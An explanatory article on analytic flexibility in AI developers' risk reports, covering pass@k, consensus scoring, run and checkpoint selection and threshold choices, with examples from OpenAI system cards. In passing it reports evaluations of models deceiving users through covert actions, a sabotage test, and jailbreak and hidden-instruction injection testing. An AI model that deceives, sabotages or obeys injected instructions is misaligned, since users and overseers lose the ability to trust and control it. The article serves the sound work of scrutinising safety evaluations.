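# Analytic flexibility and selective choice of runs, metrics and settings in AI risk reports

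## What analytic flexibility is and why it matters in AI risk reports

Analytic flexibility is the freedom to collect, analyse and report data in several defensible ways. Experimenters have to decide when to stop gathering data, which observations to discard and which of several measures to treat as the main one. If they make these decisions after seeing the results, the published finding can shift towards the one they hoped for, even if every sentence in the paper is true. Psychologists, statisticians and medical researchers have studied the problem closely. It also arises in AI developers' reports on the dangers of their own models, because the tests behind those reports leave many such decisions open.

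### System cards, tests and thresholds

A developer that releases a new AI model usually publishes a system card (also called a model card or model report), which reports the safety tests and the developer's judgements about risk. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities because they saw little consistency between existing reports, many of which omit basic details of method. They add that developers produce these documents on aggressive commercial schedules, and that the time pressure makes the people who run and review the tests more likely to make misjudgements.

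Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, such as explaining why a virology experiment failed or breaking into a simulated computer network, while behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For the system card of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, the evaluation company Apollo Research looked for covert actions, in which the model misrepresents, omits or conceals something that users or developers would consider important. Apollo found an overall deception rate of about 1% when testers had not nudged the model to deceive anyone.

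The developer's own policy determines how a score affects release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well defended target. OpenAI must not release a High model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

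No test measures these definitions directly. OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a level of performance suggesting that the model may meet the definition. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. If no test reaches its indicative threshold, the panel may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. A difference of a few points on one of these tests can therefore decide whether anyone looks further. These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI has been changing them. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model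 may move from one stage of development to the next.

Developers also choose where to set the threshold. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI compares the model with human experts on four biology tests, using three kinds of baseline. The baseline is the median expert score (22.1%) on virology troubleshooting, the experts' consensus score (54% and 80%) on two other tests, and the 80th percentile of 12 scientists with doctorates (36.4%) on the fourth. Each baseline is reasonable, but the same answers can beat one and fall short of another.

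### One result, from attempts to headline

OpenAI made choices at every step of its capture-the-flag test for GPT-5.4 Thinking, in which the model had to exploit a vulnerable program or break a cipher to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. It chose the tasks, starting with publicly available challenges that came with a working environment. It then chose a subset, having an in-house expert sort the challenges by difficulty into high-school, collegiate and professional levels and keeping only the professional ones. (OpenAI had earlier reported all three levels, and explains the change by the rise in models' abilities and its investment in more rigorous benchmarks.) It also chose the settings, giving the model a Linux machine with hacking tools preinstalled and a harness, the software around a model during a test, that let it run commands.

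The model then made 16 attempts at each challenge. OpenAI combined the results into pass@12, the expected share of challenges with at least one success in 12 attempts, and recorded it "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). This could mean the most successful 12 of the 16 attempts or the best of several passes over the whole test, which would give different figures.

OpenAI combined attempts differently elsewhere in the same card. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications through real vulnerabilities, it reported the average success rate over three attempts, to measure how consistently the model succeeds. It ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure problems. On its Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated network intrusions, one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. OpenAI concluded from these tests together that it could not rule out High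 capability, and it treated the model as High, while cautioning that excellent results on all three tests are necessary but not sufficient for that level.

The rule for combining attempts can change a reported score substantially. In Apollo Research's sabotage test, GPT-5.4 had a mean score of 0.56 and a best-of-ten score of 0.74.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such decisions researcher degrees of freedom and simulated how far four common ones can distort a psychology experiment. They generated 15,000 random samples, each representing an experiment with two groups of 20 observations drawn from the same normal distribution, so any "significant" difference between the groups was a false alarm. The conventional threshold, p < .05, allows false alarms in 5% of such experiments, but the simulated researcher could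 try a few reasonable analyses and report a finding if any of them reached significance.

| What the researcher leaves open | False alarms at p < .05 |
|---|---|
| Which of two correlated measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for gender or its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
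| Measures and sample size | 14.4% |
| Measures, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If a researcher runs *m* independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^*m*. That is just under 10% for two tests and more than half for fourteen. Several analyses of one dataset overlap, which complicates the formula, so the authors estimated the chance by simulation.

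They also ran a real experiment to reach an impossible conclusion. In the short version of their report, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by their birth dates (p = .040). That version is accurate, but it leaves out that the full experiment had 34 students, a third song and ten more questions, and that the experimenters checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p rises to .33.

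The mechanism behind the percentages in the table also applies to system cards, but the percentages themselves do not, because they come from small two-group experiments and a system card compares a score with a baseline or a threshold. The explanation given by Simmons and colleagues applies too. They attribute the problem to ambiguity about the best decision combined with the wish for a particular result, and assume that most researchers are honest.

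### Forking paths

Running only one analysis does not rule out selective choice, as *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains. Let *y* be the data, φ the analysis choices (exclusions, measures, comparisons) and *T* the resulting test. A researcher who fixes φ before seeing any data computes *T*(*y*; φ), which is sound. One who tries every φ and publishes the best is fishing. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither, and instead compute *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), a single analysis whose details they would have chosen differently if the data had been different. The chance of a false alarm therefore depends on all the analyses the researcher would have run on other data, as well as the one they ran.

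Gelman and Loken admit that it seems odd to criticise people for what they would have done with different data, but answer that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted this kind of reasoning, since a p-value is a statement about data that did not occur. One of their cases is a study that linked men's arm circumference to their views on economic redistribution. The expected pattern was not significant among American students until the researchers removed two survey items that worked poorly in the United States. They had a decent reason to remove the items, but they did so in response to the data. An evaluator who drops faulty tasks from a benchmark after seeing an odd score is in the same position.

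Suppose, for example, that a test has 20 tasks, the model has an even chance of solving each, and the indicative threshold is 12 solved. On one evaluation run, a single pass over all the tasks, the model reaches the threshold about 25% of the time. Now suppose the team distrusts any score that reaches the threshold, so it looks for a leaked answer or a bug, reruns the test and reports the second score whatever it is, but accepts lower scores as they stand. The chance of a reported crossing falls to 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. A team that instead distrusts and reruns scores below the threshold reports a crossing about 44% of the time. Neither team chooses the better of two scores, and each has a sensible reason for its check.

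Gelman and Loken note that having multiple possible analyses does little harm when real differences are large, samples are large and measurement is precise. A model that solves nearly everything or nearly nothing will score about the same under most analytic choices. The choices matter most in small tests with scores near a threshold, and many tests that are expensive to run are small. The Cyber Range, for example, has 15 scenarios, so one more pass raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

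### Outcome switching and selective reporting

The clearest cases of outcome switching, which means changing a study's main outcome after it has begun, come from medicine. The protocol for Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in young people, named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and the drug did no better than placebo on any of them. After the initial analysis, the investigators added more outcomes, of which four favoured the drug and fifteen did not. Outsiders could detect the switch by comparing the publication with the dated protocol. Readers of a system card need a similar record to tell whether pass@12 was planned as the headline metric or chosen after the results were compared.

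Selective reporting is broader and includes results that never appear. McCaslin and colleagues describe a version specific to AI, in which a developer reports test results only for models with safeguards in place. Such a model may refuse the questions and score low, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if a user got around the refusals. They also note that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular general benchmarks. They raise the possibility that this practice could spread to safety testing, but do not claim that it has.

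### A catalogue for machine learning

A group of researchers has carried the vocabulary of psychology over to machine learning and listed 44 questionable research practices, by which they mean bad practices short of fraud. Most fall under contamination (the model has in some way met the test material before), cherry-picking or misreporting. The group uses "hacking" for the choice of shared test settings after seeing the results. Six of the 44 bear most directly on risk reports:

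- Runtime hacking: trying several settings for how the model generates its output and keeping the best.
- Harness hacking: choosing the harness that turned out most favourable.
- Prompt hacking: doing the same with the wording or strategy of the instructions.
- Subset hacking: trimming a benchmark until the favoured model wins.
- Golden seed: training or tuning from many random starting values, so that a lucky one can stand for the method.
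- File drawer: leaving unfavourable benchmark studies unpublished.

The compilers think prompt hacking could plausibly be accidental, but not the other five practices. Gelman and Loken's argument suggests that this division is too neat, because a team can notice broken tasks only after an unwelcome score and remove them from its benchmark without any sense of cheating. The compilers show that each practice can occur, but they do not estimate how common it is or how much it changes scores, and they do not claim that most reported performance is spurious.

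### Which way the bias runs

Most of the practices in the catalogue push a score up, since researchers who introduce a method usually have to show that it beats the others. In a risk report, the convenient direction depends on the claim. A high score helps a developer advertise a model's coding skill, while a low score helps it place the model below a capability threshold and avoid the safeguards, delay and expense that crossing would bring. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer can get a low score without saying anything false, by counting one attempt when it could have counted twelve, using a plain harness, or marking refusals as failures.

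Both directions can matter within one document. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI says it cannot rule out High capability in cybersecurity but can rule it out in AI self-improvement. The second judgement rests partly on 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. OpenAI graded these on single attempts, and no model scored above 8.33%. The scores may be too low for any defensible choice of settings to change the judgement. Still, a reader worried that the card understates capability would want to see results on the same problems with twelve attempts, the number OpenAI allowed the model on hacking challenges.

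A cautious developer may deliberately choose the higher risk level. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it met the definition, and did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its later model Astra, and after further evaluations it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met it.

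This kind of caution changes what counts as bad practice. Under its framework, OpenAI aims to approximate the full ability an attacker could extract, using the strongest settings and the best available harness, and treats even that result as a lower bound. Drawing out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation. Trying five harnesses and reporting the best result would be harness hacking in a benchmark paper, but it is part of a safety team's job, provided the team claims only that someone could get this far with the model. The same score would be misleading as evidence that the model had improved on its predecessor, unless the predecessor was tested with the same search. And because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, it will tend to overstate what the chosen harness would achieve on a second try.

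### Deliberate, unnoticed and disclosed choices

Deliberate selection happens when someone sees several conflicting results and publishes only the convenient one. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests and Merck's five-year concealment of worrying data on its drug Vioxx as warnings from other industries, but they accuse no AI company of similar conduct. Selection can also go unnoticed, which is the forking-paths case. The evaluator makes each decision in good faith, but the result is biased because a different score would have led to a different decision. Readers can't tell the two kinds of selection apart because they see one figure either way.

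A disclosed judgement is a choice that is visible in the report, ideally with enough detail for readers to undo it. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking beats the experts' 80% if its refusals and partial answers count as successes, and falls short if they don't. For the Cyber Range, OpenAI gives the older GPT-5.2 Thinking a pass rate of 47%. It notes that this is a lower bound because the model was never fully evaluated on the newest scenarios and OpenAI assumed failure there. Readers can use the published list of passes and failures to exclude the four scenarios that have no result, which gives a pass rate of 7 out of 11, or 64%. Disclosure does not settle which percentage is better. It can also be partial. For the capture-the-flag result, OpenAI mentions a best set of attempts but does not explain how it chose the set.

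## Counting repeated attempts: pass@k and related metrics

A language model's output is partly random, so it can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. An evaluator who allows several attempts needs a rule for combining the results into one score. Depending on the rule, the same model can score 5% or 56% on the same tasks.

### From one attempt to pass@k

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails all of *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

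pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@12 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 56% |
| 20% | 20% | 93% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The choice of *k* has no effect on scores for tasks that the model always or never solves, but it has a large effect on scores for tasks that the model solves occasionally, which is how new abilities often first appear.

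Evaluators do not know *p*. They make *n* attempts, count *c* successes and estimate from those. Putting *c*/*n* in place of *p* looks natural, but it gives scores that are consistently too low, as Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The reason is that pass@k rises steeply at first and then flattens as *p* grows, so overestimating *p* adds less to the score than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. Chen and colleagues proposed a different estimator:

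pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts, drawn from the *n* attempts made, in which every attempt failed. Each group fails completely with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the fraction also equals (1 − *p*)^*k* on average, and the estimator is unbiased. If fewer than *k* attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

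If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, an estimate of its pass@12 from 16 attempts varies widely. In 44% of cases the model never succeeds and the estimate is 0%. In 37% of cases it succeeds once, which gives 75%, and in 15% it succeeds twice, which gives 95%. Three or more successes bring the estimate to almost 100%. The average estimate, weighted by these probabilities, is 46%, which is the true pass@12. Putting the observed success rate, *c*/16, into the simple formula would give 36% on average.

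*PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a coding benchmark, attributes pass@k to Kulal and colleagues in 2019 and the unbiased version to Chen's group. It also notes that the number of attempts varies widely between published results. For example, the developers of the coding model StarCoder used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a paid interface. The estimator measures the same quantity in both cases, but the result is noisier with 20 attempts.

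According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model and that *n* is reasonably large relative to *k*. The paper objects to evaluators who make a single attempt and treat the test cases run on it as separate attempts. In a hacking test, independence can also fail because the harness carries notes from one attempt to the next, or because a broken environment makes all the attempts fail together. And 16 attempts are few for *k* = 12, since a single task can then score only 0, 0.75, 0.95 or something very close to 1.

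### Averaging over tasks

A benchmark's pass@k is the mean of its tasks' pass@k values. An evaluator who averages the success rates first and then applies the pass@k formula gets a higher number, unless the model has the same success rate on every task.

Estimating pass@k from pass@1 as if all tasks were equally hard can produce a large error. GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 52.4% on expert-level hacking tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the successor model. With a 52.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, GPT-5.4 would have solved 97.6% of them within five attempts. UK AISI measured a pass@5 of 71.4% (±19.8 points), probably because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever, and extra attempts help little with either kind.

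Models with the same average success rate can therefore have very different pass@k scores. For example, a model that averages 5% over 20 tasks has a pass@12 of 46% if its chance of success per attempt is 5% on every task, 36% if its chance is 10% on half the tasks and zero on the rest, and 5% if it always solves one task and never solves the other 19.

A published pass@1 thus only narrows pass@12 to a range. For example, if the best model's true average success rate on OpenAI's 20 internal research problems is the published 8.33%, its pass@12 is between 8.33% and 65%. Only the number of successes on each problem could narrow that range further.

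### Consensus@k

Pass@k gives full credit for one success among many failures, which makes sense if somebody can recognise the success. In a hacking contest, finding the flag confirms it. But someone who asks a model ten times why a virology experiment failed may get several different answers, with no way of knowing which one is right. Consensus@k, which checks whether the most common of the *k* answers is correct, fits that situation better.

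Under majority voting, repeating the question can lower the score. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, so it scores 40% on a single attempt. With five attempts, pass@5 is 92%, but the right answer wins the vote only 32% of the time. With 15 attempts, it wins 21% of the time. Voting favors the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. It helps when the wrong answers are scattered. If the right answer has a 40% chance and three wrong answers have 20% each, consensus@5 is 51%, with ties broken at random.

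OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with human experts on a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge. The experts' 80% baseline is a consensus score, calculated by taking their most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. If the 63.33% averages single answers, it would be fairer to compare the experts' consensus score with Astra's own consensus score.

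Reports do not always make clear which kind of baseline a figure represents. For a test on faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI described the human score of 54% as the experts' consensus in the GPT-5.4 card and as the 80th percentile of experts in the Astra card. A panel's consensus score and a strong individual's score are different standards, even if they happen to be equal.

### Three rules in the GPT-5.4 card

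The cybersecurity chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains three rules for combining attempts. The table applies each rule to a hypothetical model that has a 5% chance of solving each task on a single attempt.

| Test | Attempts per task | Rule | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking contests, standard estimator | 16 | pass@12 | 46% |
| Hacking contests, most successful 12 picked | 16 | pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" | 56% |
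| CVE-Bench | 3 | pass@1 | 5% |
| Cyber Range | 16 | pass if any attempt succeeds | 56% |

The hacking contests take up two rows because the phrase about the best set is ambiguous. If OpenAI reported the best of several evaluation runs, a challenge that the model solved once in 16 attempts scores 0.75 within its run, and choosing the best run adds some upward bias. If OpenAI picked the 12 most successful attempts at each challenge, those 12 always include the single success, so the challenge scores 1. The figure labelled pass@12 is then the share of challenges solved at least once in 16 attempts.

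OpenAI applies the strict rule to CVE-Bench because an attack that takes many tries costs more and is easier to detect. It gives no comparable reason for allowing 12 or 16 attempts on other tests. Varying the number of attempts between tests is still defensible in principle, because OpenAI ties each test to a different skill that past severe attacks required: finding exploits, operating consistently and running an attack from start to finish.

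The Cyber Range is the hardest of the three to justify on those grounds, because it has the most lenient rule even though a failed intrusion could alert defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that the simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring that might stop a real intruder. The lenient rule does err on the safe side when the aim is to rule out danger.

A pass-or-fail verdict based on 16 attempts is also noisy. Two models with the same 5% chance of success per attempt would receive different verdicts about half the time. This may be why GPT-5.2-Codex passed the Leaked Token scenario while the generally stronger GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed it. A "FAIL" also doesn't establish that a model cannot do the task, since a model with a 17% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 16 attempts 5% of the time.

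### What changed, and how others count

OpenAI's current rules grew out of simpler ones. In its December 2024 card for the model o1, OpenAI gave the model 12 attempts at each hacking challenge and reported that it completed 46% of the high-school challenges and 13% of both the collegiate and the professional ones. The later pass@12 metric uses the same number, although OpenAI by then made 16 attempts.

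OpenAI kept all three GPT-5.4 rules, including the phrase about the best set, when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, it assembled 63 harder hacking challenges, and its written description of the test no longer mentions a number of attempts or a value of *k*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%, which does not correspond to a whole number of challenges out of 63. The score could be an average such as pass@12, or some challenges may not have run. OpenAI still used pass@1 over three attempts for CVE-Bench, but no longer listed the Cyber Range among its tests.

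For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI retired both the hacking contests and CVE-Bench because models had come close to the maximum score. One replacement, SRE-Bench, asks a model to work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code. OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 on it, with pass@4 at 99.2% for Astra and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing two values of *k* is an improvement, but OpenAI's definition of pass@4, the maximum accuracy that any of four trials achieved, is again somewhat ambiguous. If "accuracy" refers to each program separately, as the label suggests, this is ordinary pass@4, and a model with a 5% chance on every program would score 18.5%. If it refers to a full run of the benchmark, the same model would score only about 6%.

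ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on a browser's JavaScript engine, uses a more generous rule. Each vulnerability has 16 milestones, and OpenAI credits a model with every milestone that any of its five attempts reached. A model could score 12 out of 16 because one attempt reached six milestones and another reached six different ones. For Astra, OpenAI changed the rule so that any attempt that achieves full control earns all 16 milestones. OpenAI disclosed the change and noted that it slightly raises scores.

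UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 show why it helps to report more than one metric for the same tasks. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model UK AISI had tested, at 90.5%, and the second-highest pass@1, at 66.7%. The margins of error were 13 and 16 points, so neither ranking is certain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates that put GPT-5.5 first, with 71.4% against 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Accounts also differ on a simulated corporate intrusion, which GPT-5.5 completed in one of ten attempts according to OpenAI and in two of ten according to Digital Watch. Differences between checkpoints or between rounds of testing could explain this. Both accounts give raw counts, so readers can see that they differ by only one attempt.

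Anthropic has scored models on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, by pass@1, with 30 attempts per challenge for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 for Mythos Preview. Both models scored 100%, so no choice of *k* would change the result.

The security company Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, gives the share of challenges that a model solved at least once alongside its average success rate. The two can point in different directions. On Irregular's shorter "atomic" challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 at least once, while Astra solved 20. But in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra has the higher average success rate in all three categories:

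| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra looks more reliable on most of the challenges it can solve, while Sol solved a few more challenges at least once. The comparison is rough because the averages shift by several points between reports. OpenAI's earlier card gave Sol averages of 98%, 91% and 56% on the same suite.

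A score can also mislead when its label is missing. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had a mean score of 0.56 and a best-of-ten score of 0.74 on Apollo Research's sabotage test. It compared the model with GPT-5.3-Codex at 0.88, but didn't say which measure the 0.88 was. The gap between the models is 0.32 if it was a mean and 0.14 if it was a best-of-ten score. In the next card, Apollo's strongest comparison models, which included versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, had mean scores of 0.61 and 0.55. The 0.88 was therefore probably a best-of-ten score, unless Apollo changed the test in between.

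### Which k fits which danger

A large *k* is appropriate when an attacker can easily retry and check the result automatically. Someone looking for a flaw in software on their own computer can run a model all night and look only at the attempt that worked. For such an attacker, 12 attempts are too few. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a pass@12 of about 6%, but a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what a model can do, and the limit on attempts is one reason the results can understate its capability.

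OpenAI applies the same reasoning to its safeguard tests. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, an automated attacker tries to talk the model into giving harmful help, and OpenAI plots the model's success rate against the attacker's budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, so its failure rate is the attacker's pass@n. Because OpenAI plots a curve, it does not have to choose a single *n*.

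By contrast, OpenAI reports a per-query average for some attacks that hide instructions in web pages or files, and Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks. If every attack had the same chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent tries would get through at least once about 19% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because weaknesses tend to cluster, which is also why averages overstated UK AISI's pass@5.

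A small *k* suits an attacker who cannot afford to fail. Defenders may notice a failed intrusion, block the attacker and repair the weakness. Suppose they notice each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shut the attacker out. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

For a model with a 5% chance per attempt, this gives 100% if defenders never notice a failure, 34% if they notice one in ten, 9.5% if they notice half, and 5% if they notice every one. Pass@1 is therefore the right measure only when the first failure ends the attack. Most real targets lie between never noticing and always noticing, and the best choice of *k* depends on how well the defenders monitor, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

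Another argument for pass@1 is that it measures reliability, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a model with work. It also depends least on how many attempts the evaluator could run. However, it can make a rare but dangerous ability look negligible. For example, a 5% chance of breaking into a network is low for a contractor, but it is high for a criminal who has time to keep trying.

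### Expected cost per solve

Cost per solve is the average amount an attacker spends when retrying until an attempt succeeds, so it doesn't require choosing *k*. If each attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average and spends *a*/*p*. A model that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success, as does a model that costs $100 per attempt and succeeds half the time. The two are equally useful to an attacker with money and no need for stealth, although their pass@1 scores are 5% and 50%.

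Irregular reports the cost per success on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking scenarios. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of the 11 scenarios with an average success rate of 9%, and GPT-5.5 solved 7 with an average of 26%. The number of scenarios solved rose by 40%, while the average success rate nearly tripled and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. If Irregular divided total spending by total successes, the cost of one attempt hardly changed, and almost all of the saving came from the higher success rate. Irregular also estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token, the unit of text that developers charge for.

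Cost per success also leaves room for choice. Suppose two tasks each cost $10 per attempt, and the model succeeds on one half the time and on the other 5% of the time. The costs per success are $20 and $200, which average $110. Dividing total spending by total successes gives about $36, because most successes come from the easy task. Tasks that the model never solves have no finite cost per success, and leaving them out of the average makes the model look cheaper than it is. A better model can then appear more expensive because it solves a hard task for the first time and the high cost of that task enters the average. Prices also change, so a dollar figure goes out of date faster than a success rate, but reporting tokens per success avoids that problem.

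Cost per solve is a good substitute for pass@*k* at large *k*, since both describe an attacker who can keep trying. It is only a partial substitute at *k* = 1, because an attacker who needs stealth loses access as well as money when an attempt fails, and the evaluator would have to put a price on that lost access.

### When the choice becomes selective

An evaluator who makes 16 attempts per task can compute every value from pass@1 to pass@16 from the same data. For the model with a 5% chance on every task, these values range from 5% to 56%. If the indicative threshold is 50%, pass@13 is below it at 48.7% and pass@14 is above it at 51.2%. The evaluator could justify the higher figure on the grounds that retries are easy, or the lower one on the grounds that the task requires stealth. Because good reasons are available for either choice, giving one is only weak evidence that the evaluator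 chose *k* before seeing the results.

The choice of k becomes selective when the result influences it, as in Gelman and Loken's forking paths. A team that sees a worrying pass@12 may reason that real attackers must limit their attempts to avoid detection, and switch to pass@1. The team would not have considered this if pass@12 had been reassuring.

Fixing *k* early is not enough if the threshold was set for a different *k*. A 50% threshold is much easier to reach with the best of 16 attempts than with a single attempt. If human experts answered each question once, a model's pass@12 does not show that it outperforms them. Nor does a new model's pass@12 show progress over an older model's pass@1. A developer who raises *k* between two releases should rescore the older model at the new *k*, which takes little work if the developer made enough attempts and kept a record of each.

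None of this makes OpenAI's use of three rules in one chapter selective. It gave each test a purpose, repeated the rules for GPT-5.5 and reached the more cautious conclusion. The weaknesses are narrower. The term "best set" is ambiguous, OpenAI states no reason for choosing 12 and 16, and the description of the hacking contests for GPT-5.6 Sol no longer gives the attempt count. That omission matters much less for a model that scored 96.7% and exceeded the High threshold than it would for one that scored just below the threshold.

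## Choosing which runs and model versions are reported

Pass@k and consensus@k combine attempts within one evaluation run, but a developer usually has several runs to choose from because it tests a model repeatedly during development and saves many checkpoints. Scores vary by chance between runs of equally good models, and checkpoints can also differ in ability.

### Sampling noise in a score

Suppose a model solves each of *n* tasks with probability *p*, and its result on one task has no effect on the others. Its score then varies from run to run with a standard deviation known as the standard error:

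SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points on 100 tasks and 11 points on 20 tasks. On 100 tasks, about 73% of runs land within 5 points of the true rate, and 96% land within 10. The standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI gives CVE-Bench scores of 86.27% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 83.33% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. These match 88 and 85 successes in 102 attempts, three at each of the 34 challenges. If the attempts were independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is too small to show that the larger model is better at this test. On the 20 internal research problems, the smaller model scored higher, at 7.5% against 4.16%. One pass over 20 problems, each marked right or wrong, can only produce multiples of 5%,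 so OpenAI probably averaged several passes, but it doesn't state how many.

The formula applies when each run uses a fresh sample of tasks. If an evaluator reruns the same 100 tasks, the scores usually vary less. A model that always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest scores 50% on every run. A model with a 90% chance of solving each task in one half and a 10% chance for each task in the other has a standard error of 3 points. Shared faults, such as a server failure that ruins twenty tasks at once, make scores vary more than the formula predicts.

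### The best and the worst of ten

Suppose a developer has ten equally good checkpoints, each with a true rate of 50%, and runs each one once on 100 tasks. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, or about 8 percentage points here. The best checkpoint will therefore score about 58% and the worst about 42%.

| Independent runs | Average best score | Average worst score | Chance that at least one reaches 60% |
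|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 13% |
| 10 | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| 20 | 59% | 41% | 44% |
| 50 | 61% | 39% | 76% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, and new runs of the same checkpoint would still average 50%. Choosing a golden seed exploits the same effect during training.

A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold would benefit from reporting the lowest score instead. If a model's true success rate is 60% and the indicative threshold is 55%, a single run on 100 tasks scores below the threshold about 13% of the time. The lowest of ten runs does so about 75% of the time.

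These figures assume the runs are independent. Checkpoints from one training run are usually tested on the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the highest of ten scores is about 55% instead of 58%.

Real differences between checkpoints widen the spread of scores. If their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten will score about 61%, but its true rate will average only about 55%. Choosing that checkpoint is still sensible, because it is probably better than most of the others. However, half of its apparent lead is luck and will disappear on a second test. A developer can therefore fairly release the best-scoring checkpoint if it publishes a score from a new test instead of the one used for selection.

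### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 release with a score from a different version of the model. The score came from LMArena's Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Meta's entry ranked second and that Meta acknowledged using an "experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters.

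LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, in which the entry gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the entry fell to fifth place. The standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautions that score gaps between models are often small, so the 30-place drop from the entry's original rank may make the difference look larger than it was.

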